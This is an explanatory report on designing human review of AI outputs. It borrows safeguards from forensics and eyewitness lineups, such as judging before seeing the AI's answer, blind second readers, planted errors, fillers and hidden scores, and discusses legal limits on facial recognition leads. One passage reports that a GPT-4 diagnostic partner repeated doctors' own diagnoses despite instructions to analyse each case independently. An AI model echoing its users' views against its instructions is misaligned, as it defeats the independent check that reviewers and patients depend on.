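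Under LSU-E, reviewers should see the AI's answer late because it is highly biasing, though usually relevant to their task. They can also see its parts in sequence, starting with quoted passages, then the reasoning, and finally the verdict and any confidence score. This order fits Jain and colleagues' finding that quotations alone helped raters without misleading them.

The limits on changes are harder to apply to AI review. A suspect's fingerprint isn't evidence of what the crime-scene print shows, but an AI's answer may well be a better reading of the material than the reviewer's own. When it is, capping the number of changes would block good corrections. Allowing only additions might suit a safety inspection, where a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm, but it would let reviewers add false findings and prevent them from withdrawing any. The limit based on confidence is the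 most suitable, because it can bring in another person without forbidding the change.

### One finding, step by step

In a hypothetical case like those in the Los Angeles study by Worledge and colleagues, a company that buys debts sued a debtor on 1 February 2024. The company had to sue within four years of the debtor's last payment, and a sworn declaration had to support the date of that payment. The AI assistant has concluded that the company sued too late.

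1. A court attorney reads the file without the assistant's output. She finds a payment dated 10 March 2020 and records "in time", the page number and a confidence of 70%.
2. The software locks her entry. It then shows the passages the assistant relied on, but not its conclusion. One is a table that gives the last payment as 3 November 2019.
3. She goes back to the file and discovers that the bank returned the March payment unpaid. She records "too late", the new page number and a confidence of 95%.
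4. The software shows the assistant's conclusion, which agrees with hers. She leaves her confidence where it is, since she has already used the assistant's evidence.

Anyone who reads the record later can see that she changed her mind because of a returned payment. The record would also show if she had changed it only after seeing the conclusion and couldn't name a page as her reason. Her agreement would then deserve much less weight.

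If she had been 95% sure of her first answer, changing it would trigger a blind review, in which a colleague would receive the file with neither answer attached. If the colleague also found the returned payment, the court would have confirmation from someone the assistant had not influenced. If not, the judge would know the date needed a closer look.

### Does answering first improve the final answer?

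Early experiments with lay people had mixed results. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Green and Chen found marginal gains when people made their own predictions before seeing an AI's, while an earlier study by Fogliato found no difference. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues found that people who answered first relied less on wrong advice. They were testing "cognitive forcing", or designing a system so that people have to think before they can rely on it.

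Fogliato and colleagues then tested 19 professional veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessments from the start, while the other eight recorded their own first and could then revise them. When the AI rated a finding as at least 60% likely, a red triangle appeared beside it.

Radiologists who saw the AI's assessments from the start reported 71% of the findings it had flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The triangle itself seems to have influenced their decisions. Among those who saw it from the start, the share of findings reported rose from 20% just below the 60% line to 48% just above it. Among those who answered first, the share rose from 25% to 40%.

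Answering before they saw the AI's answer helped radiologists avoid some of the AI's mistakes, but they also benefited less when it was right. On the findings that experts agree on most easily, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who didn't. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. Overall accuracy was almost the same in the two groups.

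Radiologists changed their first answer for only 70 of 10,560 findings, and for about 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so many of the answers they kept must have been wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to say they would ask a colleague.

Doctors in a newer trial were much more willing to revise their answers. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before consulting it and 82% afterwards. The gap between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, but the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.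 Among those who answered first, scores on these decisions rose after the AI's advice in 52 cases and fell in 12.

These doctors may have changed their minds more readily because GPT-4 gave reasons and compared its assessment with theirs, while the veterinary tool gave a percentage and a triangle. Adding a diagnosis to a list is also easier than changing a "no" to a "yes".

In the same trial, the model often repeated diagnoses that doctors had already given it, despite instructions to analyse each case independently first. The doctors who answered first may therefore have received less useful advice than those who consulted the model at the start. The two judgments stay separate only if the AI answers in a session that doesn't contain the doctor's view.

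*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 review of many studies, compared how the two orders affected reading time for lung scans.

| | AI's answer available at once | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Dog X-rays: reported the findings the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Dog X-rays: overall accuracy (AI alone: 94%) | 91% | 90% |
| Written cases: overall score (AI alone: 87–90%) | 85% | 82% |
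| Written cases: average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Lung scans: change in reading time with AI | 11 seconds shorter | 78 seconds longer |

None of the time differences in the table is statistically significant, though the difference for written cases became significant after the researchers excluded doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

Answering first doesn't fully protect people from the AI's errors. In a face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, everyone answered before seeing the system's decision, and many still switched to its wrong answers. Telling people to disregard the AI doesn't work well either. Hua and colleagues describe an early study in which people followed a program's labels even when told to ignore them. But neither experiment compared the two orders, so we can't tell from them whether seeing the AI's answer first would have been worse.

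The evidence on documents has the same gap. Worledge and colleagues compared students who had an assistant with students who didn't, but they didn't test whether a rule to answer first would have helped or hurt either group. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several ways to make people think before accepting an AI's plan and draft for a piece of writing. Only some of these methods differed significantly in how often people missed the AI's errors.

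*DOCUEVAL* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that enforces this rule for reviewers of documents such as grant proposals and scientific papers. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can open the AI's. The tool then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated it on a single research paper and did not measure its effect on reviewers. They also say its explanations let reviewers check the AI's claims without redoing the whole evaluation, but the rule requires reviewers to do a whole evaluation first.

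### A second reviewer who sees neither answer

Many breast screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied how seeing the first reader's marks affects the second reader. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms of 220 women, with marks from an AI in about half the cases and from another radiologist in the rest.

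| First reader's result for a breast | Number | Second reader changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| Raised a false alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly found nothing | 998 | 55 (6%) |

Second readers did not detect 32 of the 52 missed cancers. Those cancers may have been hard for anybody to see, or the absence of a mark may have reassured the second reader. The study had no group that worked without the marks, so it can't separate these explanations.

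The second reader agreed with the first in 93% of cases when the first was a radiologist and 80% when it was the AI. When the first reader was wrong, the odds that the second would correct the mistake were about twice as high if the AI had made it. Sossavi and colleagues take this to mean that radiologists examine an AI's opinion more sceptically than a colleague's. But the AI's mistakes may also have been more obvious. Second readers rejected 63% of its false alarms about large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those about harmless lumps.

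They also did better when they knew whether the marks came from the AI or a colleague. Showing a reviewer the first answer but hiding its source may therefore be worse than showing both. A properly blind review hides the answer as well as its source.

Blinding can fail because of small details in how cases reach the reviewer. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German programme in which the AI's "normal" tag appeared in the radiologists' worklist before they opened the images. A second reviewer who receives only disputed cases can also guess the first result, much as a witness at a showup can guess why the police have brought someone over. Mixing in some undisputed cases would make the result harder to guess.

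### What a record of changes can do

Psychologists who study advice often use a design called the judge-advisor system, in which a person answers, receives advice, and answers again. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used this design with AI advice and included a confidence rating with each answer. Recording both answers lets researchers see how often people moved towards the advice and whether the move made them right or wrong. An organisation that records both answers can check the same things in its own reviewers.

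Recording a judgment first can also show which reviewers are accurate without the AI. According to *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, the average person makes mistakes on 10% to 30% of face-matching questions, but some people are nearly perfect and others barely beat chance. Once everyone has seen the AI's answer, their final answers become more alike, which hides those differences.

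Recording first judgments can also lead people to make worse decisions. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers made a choice, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise. Those who knew that a human resources evaluator would see how much they relied on the AI accepted about 14% fewer recommendations, and so lost some of the accuracy they would have gained. A reviewer might likewise stick to a bad first answer to avoid looking weak. Organisations can reduce this pressure by using the records to study the review procedure instead of grading individual changes, though they would still need to consult the records when a particular decision goes wrong.

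### When AI-informed readings do better

The best evidence against a strict rule of judging first comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

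In the AI group, the software first rated each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that one radiologist read the examinations rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The software also marked suspicious regions and, according to AJMC (2026), gave them scores from 1 to 98. The radiologists used this information as they read, so their judgments were aided by the software. The request for a second reading also revealed that the software had given the examination a rating of 10.

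Screening detected 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. The rest were interval cancers, which were diagnosed between screenings. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. AI-informed reading found a larger share of cancers than two separate readings, with no more false alarms and less work for radiologists.

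The size of the benefit to patients is less certain. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Together with the detection shares, those rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. So screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, perhaps at a worse stage, and some might never have caused harm.

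The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, including the ratings, the marks and the smaller number of readings. It didn't include radiologists who read first and then saw the AI's marks, an approach that might have worked even better, or worse. But it does show that the result can be good even when the reviewer isn't independent of the AI. The radiologists' job was to find cancers, and nobody needed to treat their agreement with the software as a second piece of evidence.

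### The cost of judging first

Recording a judgment first can mean reviewing each case twice. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* points out that several countries already struggle to supply two radiologists for each mammogram. At the advertising company studied by Agarwaal and colleagues, a review cost about $1.40 with the AI's findings on the screen and $1.00 without them. Doing both reviews would cost up to $2.40, although the second would probably be faster.

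The gap between the time available and the time needed is larger in courts. Los Angeles attorneys handle up to 30,000 debt cases a year at about four minutes each, which adds up to 2,000 hours. The research assistants who established the correct answers for Worledge and colleagues took 14.1 minutes per case. At that pace, reading every case carefully and unaided would take about 7,000 hours.

Attorneys would need much less time, about 350 hours a year, if they carefully read only a random 5% of cases before seeing the assistant's output. This wouldn't protect the other 95% of decisions, but it would show how often the assistant and an unaided attorney disagree, and how often the attorney then changes a right answer to a wrong one. As the insurance example showed, nobody can work out how strongly a reviewer's agreement supports the assistant's answer without such figures.

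A required first answer can also become a formality. A tired reviewer who knows that one click will show the AI's answer has little reason to work hard before clicking, and a careless first answer adds almost nothing, even though it is independent of the AI. In the advertising study, one reviewer's attention faded even when no AI answer was coming.

Some tasks are too large for anyone to judge unaided. An attorney can read the roughly 55 pages in a debt case, but nobody can read thousands of replies to a government consultation before checking an AI's summary of them. The reviewer can still read a random sample and write down the main themes before seeing the AI's summary. Software can also help people find relevant passages without suggesting a conclusion. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment in which 206 law students reviewed legal complaints. AI highlighting cut their time by 30%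 with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries improved neither speed nor quality.

Splitting a task into smaller questions is another option, but reviewers can lose the benefit of the AI's correct answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people who saw the AI's candidate answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions without seeing those answers weren't swayed by them, but on the questions the AI got right, they scored 25 points lower than people who saw its answers and about 8 points lower than people with no help.

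Another reason to have reviewers do some work unaided, even when it slows them down, is that they may eventually lose the ability to judge alone if they never do it. According to the review of lung scans, radiologists who read a scan before seeing the AI's marks practise their own skills, while those who see the marks from the start can't "unsee" them.

### Combining two answers

Once an organisation has separate answers from a person and an AI, it has to decide what to do when they differ. Suppose the AI is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, a reviewer working alone is right on 750, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 700 questions and are right on 675 of those. On the other 300, the AI is right 225 times and the reviewer 75 times.

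| What happens when they disagree | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|
| The reviewer always keeps their own answer | 750 |
| The reviewer chooses as if by tossing a coin | 825 |
| The AI's answer always stands | 900 |
| Somebody looks again and settles 95% of the disagreements correctly | 960 |

Reviewers who take a second look at the disagreements beat the AI only if they settle more than 75% of them correctly. If they can't, overruling the AI makes the result worse, as it did when people checked a very accurate face-matching system. The veterinary radiologists were close to the first row, because they kept their own answer in about 95% of disagreements. Even when reviewers can't beat the AI, their unaided answers help locate its errors, because the AI is wrong on 25% of the questions where the two disagree and on fewer than 4% of those where they agree. If the two tend to make the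 same mistakes, more of the errors will be on questions where they agree, and a second look at disagreements will miss them.

A fixed rule is better when the question has a few possible answers, similar cases come up often, and past records can be used to measure how accurate the reviewers and the AI are. The rule might be to use the AI's answer, average the two scores, or use people's answers only when the AI's confidence is low. Averaging worked well in the face-matching study by Phillips and colleagues because nobody could reject the machine's correct answers.

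Revision is better when somebody can settle the disagreement by checking a fact, as the attorney did with the returned payment. It also makes sense when the reviewer has information that the AI lacks, such as what a patient said that morning. Some answers, such as two different treatment plans, can't be sensibly averaged.

Organisations can use a rule to choose which cases to discuss and let people decide them. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a discussion meeting, even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This approach did better than the usual two readings.

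Replacing one of the two radiologists would save more labour. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's software with radiologists on about 116,000 British mammograms. Of the cancers diagnosed over 39 months of follow-up, the software had caught 54% and the first radiologist 44%, though the software raised slightly more false alarms. In a simulation, using it as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran it at 12 screening sites, its scores had shifted enough that they had to reset the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. A rule based on last year's accuracy can go wrong in the same way, and an organisation that regularly samples unaided judgments has a chance to notice.

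## Can fillers, warnings and hidden scores be used in AI review?

Recording a judgment first delays when a reviewer sees the AI's answer, while other lineup safeguards change what the reviewer sees. Organisations can add answers they know to be wrong, warn reviewers that the right answer may be missing, or remove hints such as scores. Each has a drawback. Psychologists now disagree about showing candidates one at a time, which many used to recommend.

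### Lists with no wrong answer

When facial recognition software returns 20 candidates, any of them might be the culprit, so nobody can tell from an examiner's choice alone that it is a mistake. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* compares such a list to a lineup made up entirely of suspects, which Wixted and Wells have likened to "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer". The article recommends adding fillers who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who were already dead. If an examiner picks one of them, the police know at once that the choice is wrong. Fillers taken from the software's own list would not give that certainty, because one of them might be the culprit. But adding people makes the list longer, and the article cites evidence that people are less accurate with longer lists.

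Wells and colleagues proposed something similar for fingerprints and other forensic comparisons in 2013. In their filler-control method, also called an evidence lineup, the examiner compares the crime-scene print with the suspect's print and at least one print from someone known to be innocent. The examiner doesn't know which print is the suspect's, so hearing that the suspect confessed can't make that particular print look like a better match. Quigley-McBride and Wells reported in *Filler Samples Neutralize Contextual Bias in Forensic Examination* (2017) that the method protected the suspect's print from this bias, and they published a fuller study in 2018. The method also exposes some errors, and Wells and colleagues hoped that learning about them would make examiners less overconfident.

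*Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* (2025) reports two experiments on that last hope, one with 347 university students and one with 105 forensic science students. Participants compared eight crime-scene prints with either the suspect's print alone or the suspect's print and three fillers. Anyone who picked a filler learned immediately that it belonged to an innocent person.

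| | Students: suspect's print only | Students: with fillers | Forensic students: suspect's print only | Forensic students: with fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect guilty: matched the suspect | 68% | 39% | 67% | 45% |
| Suspect guilty: matched a filler | – | 41% | – | 35% |
| Suspect guilty: found no match | 32% | 21% | 33% | 20% |
| Suspect innocent: matched the suspect | 36% | 13% | 30% | 10% |
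| Suspect innocent: matched a filler | – | 60% | – | 53% |
| Suspect innocent: found no match | 64% | 27% | 70% | 37% |

Fillers cut false matches to innocent suspects by about two-thirds, but they also prevented many correct matches. Among the university students, the likelihood ratio of a match to the suspect rose from 1.9 to 2.9. A finding of "no match" became much weaker evidence of innocence, because participants with fillers gave that answer nearly as often when the suspect was guilty as when he was innocent.

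The feedback didn't correct overconfidence. With fillers, participants' confidence in their matches exceeded their accuracy by 28 percentage points in both experiments, while without fillers the two were about equal. Picking one print out of four is harder than judging a single pair, and people tend to be more overconfident on harder tasks. But the 28-point gap includes matches to fillers, which a laboratory would discard. When university students were over 90% confident that the suspect's print matched, they were right 93% of the time with fillers and 75% without.

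The results also show that fillers can give a misleading estimate of hidden errors. When the suspect was innocent, the university students chose each filler 20% of the time on average and the suspect's print 13% of the time. The fillers apparently looked more like the crime-scene prints than the innocent suspects' prints did. A laboratory that assumed fillers and innocent suspects' prints were equally similar to the crime-scene prints would have overestimated its false matches by about half.

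Professionals respond differently to fillers. In *The impact of evidence lineups on fingerprint expert decisions*, 43 experienced examiners made fewer correct identifications with fillers and called more comparisons inconclusive. They rarely made errors, but the fillers occasionally exposed an otherwise hidden one. Laboratories could limit the extra work by using fillers only when a second examiner checks a match. *Practical Solutions to Forensic Contextual Bias* reports that this approach also reduced wrong matches.

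### Planting errors among real outputs

Hiding an AI's answer among three wrong ones would make a reviewer's job harder in the same way. An organisation can avoid this by planting wrong outputs among the real ones, so that the reviewer still judges one output at a time. Similarly, airport software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Max Guyll and Stephanie Madon have proposed a version for forensic laboratories, in which an intermediary gives the examiner the real pair of prints and a mock pair with a known answer, without saying which is which. *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* describes their idea as promising but untested.

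The Houston Forensic Science Center has planted whole test cases in its laboratories since 2015. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how quality staff invent suspects, prepare evidence and send it in through the police property room. They aim for test cases to make up about 5% of the caseload. By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 861 of them. The laboratory rated every result satisfactory, and analysts had recognised 51 of the cases as tests.

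Some cases rated satisfactory still contained mistakes. In one, an analyst captured only parts of some text messages, and in another, staff overlooked a ticked box asking for fingerprint processing. The laboratory changed its procedures after both. The invented cases may also have been easier than real ones. In a separate part of the programme, a second firearms examiner repeated 40 examinations without seeing the first examiner's conclusion, and the two initially disagreed in eight.

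### Estimating how many errors a reviewer accepts

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 2,000 AI outputs, of which 100 are planted errors.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 planted errors | 88 | 12 |
| 1,900 real outputs | 108 | 1,792 |

The reviewer accepted 12% of the planted errors. The sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 7% to 20%.

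To estimate how many real errors got through, the organisation has somebody carefully investigate the 108 real outputs that the reviewer rejected. Suppose 88 of them were wrong. If *a* is the share of errors the reviewer accepts, then

real errors accepted = real errors caught × *a* ÷ (1 − *a*).

With *a* at 12%, about 12 real errors got through. At the two ends of the interval, the figure is about 7 or 22.

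These numbers also give the likelihood ratio of the reviewer's approval. About 100 of the real outputs were wrong, so about 1,800 were right. The reviewer accepted all but 20 of those, or 99%. Dividing 99% by 12% gives a ratio of about 8, though it could plausibly be from 5 to 14. The organisation can use this ratio even if the reviewer saw the AI's answer first, because the planted errors went through the same procedure.

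Four hundred planted errors with the same acceptance rate would narrow the interval to between 9% and 16%. If a reviewer accepts none of the planted errors, the true rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of tests, by a common rule of thumb. The Houston analysts had completed 107 test cases in fingerprint comparison, so even if they had made no mistakes, their true error rate could have been nearly 3%. For the same reason, a couple of dozen planted errors per reviewer are too few to rank individual reviewers.

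### When planted errors mislead

The calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If the reviewer catches 88% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, about 59 real errors get through instead of 12. *The impact of fillers on lineup performance* reports a similar problem in simulated lineups where an innocent suspect looked very much like the culprit. Adding fillers had no effect when the fillers were poor or only fair matches to the culprit.

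The AI's own wrong answers, on cases where people have established the truth separately, are a better source of planted errors than the mistakes reviewers caught in the past, which leave out every mistake that nobody noticed. The Los Angeles debt study by Worledge and colleagues produced about 100 such answers. Planted errors should come from the system now in use, because a better system may make errors that are harder to catch. Edakoth and colleagues found this with stricter face-matching settings. A police force that switched to a strict setting but still planted errors from a loose one would badly underestimate how many errors its reviewers accept.

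Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. Houston analysts spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat to be a police officer's. One noticed fingerprints on a crowbar where nobody using it would put their hands. They recognised 31 of 284 drug cases but only one of 107 fingerprint comparisons. An AI reviewer might notice that the planted errors are always altered dates, or that they come from an older model with a different style.

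People may work more carefully when they know they are being tested, and *Blind testing in firearms* warns that announced tests may therefore overstate analysts' accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors on disguised samples than on declared ones. The Houston laboratory gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for identifying a test and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. If reviewers report the tests they recognise, the organisation can leave those out of its estimate and make the next ones more realistic.

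Planting errors can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. If 1% of real outputs are wrong and planted errors make up another 5%, reviewers see errors about six times as often. People tend to miss things they rarely see, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors during the test than before it. This helps while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate won't apply once it stops. Frequent planted errors may also make reviewers distrust a good AI and reject more of its right answers, so the organisation should tell them afterwards which outputs were tests.

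Somebody must also make sure that a planted error does no harm if a reviewer accepts it. A false diagnosis, for example, must never reach a patient's record. The Houston staff invented only property and nonviolent crimes, which examiners searched in the local database, so the staff's own fingerprints stayed out of state and federal searches. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme like theirs needs at least two full-time staff. Planting errors in software is probably cheaper, but somebody still has to prepare the errors and keep them realistic.

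Planted errors work best when an output is clearly right or wrong, like a date or an amount. Open-ended text is harder to test this way, because a public consultation has many acceptable summaries and no natural set of wrong ones. A tester can insert a false statement into a summary or delete a theme that appears in hundreds of replies. Those tests would measure whether reviewers notice inventions and omissions, but not whether they notice a summary that makes every objection sound slightly less reasonable.

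### Warnings and "none of these"

A warning that the culprit may be absent is one of the simplest lineup safeguards. In Malpass and Devine's experiment, witnesses made false picks less than half as often with this warning as with instructions implying that the culprit was there. In experiments cited by Bell and colleagues, witnesses guessed more when the instructions implied that the culprit was probably in the lineup, but they became no better or worse at detecting whether he was. A warning therefore prevents false identifications mainly by discouraging guesses, so it will also prevent some correct identifications that would have been lucky guesses.

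A warning that an AI makes mistakes is unlikely to help reviewers find a particular mistake. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the AI's full output misled raters despite such warnings. A blanket warning applies equally to every answer, so it can make reviewers more suspicious without showing them where to look. Telling them how often the AI is wrong on the type of question in front of them might help more.

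A form that lists the AI's candidate answers should also include "none of these", since otherwise a reviewer has to choose a wrong answer whenever the right one is missing. The option is easy to add, but it isn't enough by itself. In the simulated facial recognition searches, most participants picked an innocent man even though they had this option.

Reviewers could also be allowed to answer "not sure". Steblay (2012), in *Reduction of False Convictions through Improved Identification Procedures*, a report to the US Department of Justice, found that witnesses were more accurate when they could give this answer. In AI review, an output marked "not sure" can go to someone with more time or expertise, if such a person is available.

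A "not sure" option also complicates the error rate. Suppose a reviewer accepts 12 of 100 planted errors, rejects 60 and marks 28 "not sure". The reviewer has accepted 12% of all the errors, or 17% of those they gave a definite answer on. If the organisation uses the unsure outputs anyway, 40% of the errors get through. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* finds a similar problem in tests of forensic examiners, where error rates reported as low as 0.4% could be at least 8.4% after allowing for unanswered questions, even with "inconclusive" counted as correct. They could be over 28% with "inconclusive" counted as a missing answer. An organisation should therefore decide how to count "not sure" before it sees the results.

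### Hidden scores and shuffled lists

Hiding the AI's score is the nearest equivalent to using a lineup administrator who doesn't know who the suspect is. Fingerprint experts have long accepted part of the reason for hiding scores. SWGFAST's *Position Statement on the Role of AFIS Ranks and Scores* (2011), from an American working group on fingerprint standards, rules out using a search program's ranks and scores to reach or state a conclusion. But examiners can follow that rule and still look harder at the print with the highest score.

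The strictest proposal in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* is to hide the scores, shuffle the candidates and leave out their criminal records and other biographical details. A less strict option is to reveal the scores after examiners have recorded a decision. In 2023, the Dutch police hid candidates' names from examiners and were considering hiding scores and shuffling the list, according to *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*. The paper called for more research first on how these changes would affect examiners and their work.

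Searching a shuffled list takes examiners longer. If the software puts the right print first in 95% of successful searches, an examiner who starts at the top will usually find it immediately, but in a shuffled list of 15 it will be eighth on average. According to the article, examiners who get used to finding the match at the top may skip the lower candidates, so the extra work has some value. When the right print isn't in the database, a careful examiner has to check every candidate whether or not the list is shuffled.

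Shuffling the answers doesn't always hide which one the AI prefers, because a well-written answer can attract reviewers even if they can't see its score. This may be why people in the study by Shi and colleagues seldom corrected the Sonnet model's top choice, even when the list was shuffled.

Hiding scores can also deprive reviewers of useful information. The fact-checker that Jain and colleagues tested was far more accurate when it was confident, and a reviewer who can't see its confidence may spend as much time on the safe answers as on the doubtful ones. The software can instead keep the scores hidden but use them to select answers for more careful review, mixing in some high-scoring answers so that reviewers can't guess the scores.

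Hiding scores may achieve little if the AI's answer is still visible, since adding scores made no significant difference in Carragher and Hancock's face-matching experiments. There is a stronger case for hiding them in long candidate lists, where a score can make one candidate stand out before the examiner has looked at any.

### One at a time or all together?

*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* also recommends showing examiners one candidate at a time. The idea comes from the sequential lineup, which Rod Lindsay and Gary Wells introduced in 1985. The witness decides about each photograph before seeing the next, doesn't know how many there are, and can't go back. This is supposed to stop the witness from comparing the faces and picking whichever looks most like the culprit.

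Early results favoured sequential lineups, in which witnesses see the photographs one at a time. Steblay reports that in a 2001 analysis of many experiments, witnesses picked an innocent suspect 27% of the time when they saw the photographs together and 9% when they saw them one at a time. In 2011, Steblay, Jennifer Dysart and Wells published a larger analysis of 72 tests, which also favoured sequential lineups. So did a field test with police in Tucson, Arizona.

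The 2011 analysis judged lineups by the rate at which witnesses picked the culprit divided by the rate at which they picked an innocent suspect. Critics object that this ratio can rise just because witnesses become more cautious. For example, if witnesses pick 69% of culprits and 16% of innocent suspects, the ratio is about 4. If they then demand a closer match before picking anyone, they might pick 50% of culprits and 7% of innocent suspects. The ratio rises to about 7, although they are no better at telling culprits from innocent suspects.

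Later researchers tried to separate how cautious witnesses are from how well they can tell culprits and innocent suspects apart. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, analysed an online experiment by Ayala and colleagues with 6,230 participants. The published counts show that participants picked the culprit 64% of the time when they saw the photographs together and 56% when they saw them one at a time. They picked an innocent suspect about 7% of the time with either method. Wixted and Mickes also found an advantage for showing the photographs together in data from 348 lineups run by Houston police. But nobody knows which of those suspects were guilty, so that result depends on their statistical model.

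Other evidence suggests that the difference is small or doesn't exist. Bell and colleagues describe the advantage of showing photographs together as small but consistent when researchers pool several experiments. *Do sequential lineups impair underlying discriminability?* reanalysed older experiments in which the sequential lineup ended as soon as the witness picked someone, and found no systematic difference in witnesses' underlying ability. The 76 scientists surveyed by Seale-Carlisle, Quigley-McBride and colleagues (2024) in *New insights on expert opinion about eyewitness memory research* were divided over which method is better.

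Designers of AI review tools therefore shouldn't treat one-at-a-time presentation as an established safeguard. A reviewer who sees several answers together can notice where they differ and check those points against the source, but may also pick the best of several wrong answers. A tool could show all the answers together and ask the reviewer to accept or reject each one separately, though this design would need its own test.

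## Do legal limits on relying on AI outputs work?

Organisations can usually choose whether to use such safeguards. Lawmakers and courts have begun to require them, mostly for police who use facial recognition. Under the most common rule, police may follow up a search result as an investigative lead, but it doesn't give them probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American police need for an arrest.

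Many officers ignore the rule. The police in Florence, Kentucky, had a lead-only policy, according to the complaint that ID Tech describes, and still arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on a wrong match. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, blames wrongful arrests in Florida on police who treated search results as probable cause. Most of the departments whose records the Washington Post could check had made arrests with no independent evidence. Even an officer who obeys the rule must decide what other evidence an arrest needs, which a lead-only policy may not specify.

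### What counts as corroboration?

A 2024 Maryland law requires "additional, independently obtained evidence establishing probable cause or a positive identification". Police would normally treat a witness's choice of the suspect from a lineup as a positive identification, so a detective could read the law as allowing the sequence of search, lineup and warrant that led to the wrongful arrests in Detroit. The ACLU of Maryland asked the state police to specify in their model policy that a lineup doesn't meet this requirement.

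A lookalike can fool both facial recognition software and a witness, so a lineup is weak corroboration of a match. Phone records can also mislead, but not because two people look alike.

A hypothetical example shows the difference. Suppose one lead in ten is right. In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, witnesses with the largest database picked 55% of culprits and 20% of innocent lookalikes, a likelihood ratio of 2.75. Suppose also that phone records place a guilty suspect near the scene 80% of the time, and an innocent suspect there 1% of the time if he lives far away and 10% if he lives nearby.

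| Evidence added to the lead | Chance that the suspect is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Witness picks the suspect from a lineup | 23% |
| Phone near the scene, suspect lives nearby | 47% |
| Phone near the scene, suspect lives nearby, and witness picks him | 71% |
| Phone near the scene, suspect lives far away | 90% |

American courts don't attach a percentage to probable cause, so we can't tell from these figures whether an arrest would be lawful. But a rule that requires only "corroboration" doesn't distinguish between the 23% case and the 90% case.

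### The Detroit settlement

Detroit's rules are much more specific, and as of December 2024 the ACLU knew of no other police department that had matched them. They come from the settlement of Robert Williams's lawsuit. The settlement is an exhibit to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024).

The settlement bars police from making an arrest, or requesting an arrest warrant, based on a facial recognition lead and a lineup identification unless they also have "additional independent reliable evidence". Police need evidence beyond the lead before the lineup too, because a supervisor must first confirm an "independent basis" for believing that the suspect committed the crime. The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* describes a lineup based solely on such a lead as rigged.

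Other terms address particular failures in Williams's case:

- Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view a lineup. The security consultant who picked Williams had seen only the video.
- Lineups must be double-blind, and officers may not tell the witness that facial recognition contributed to the suspect's inclusion.
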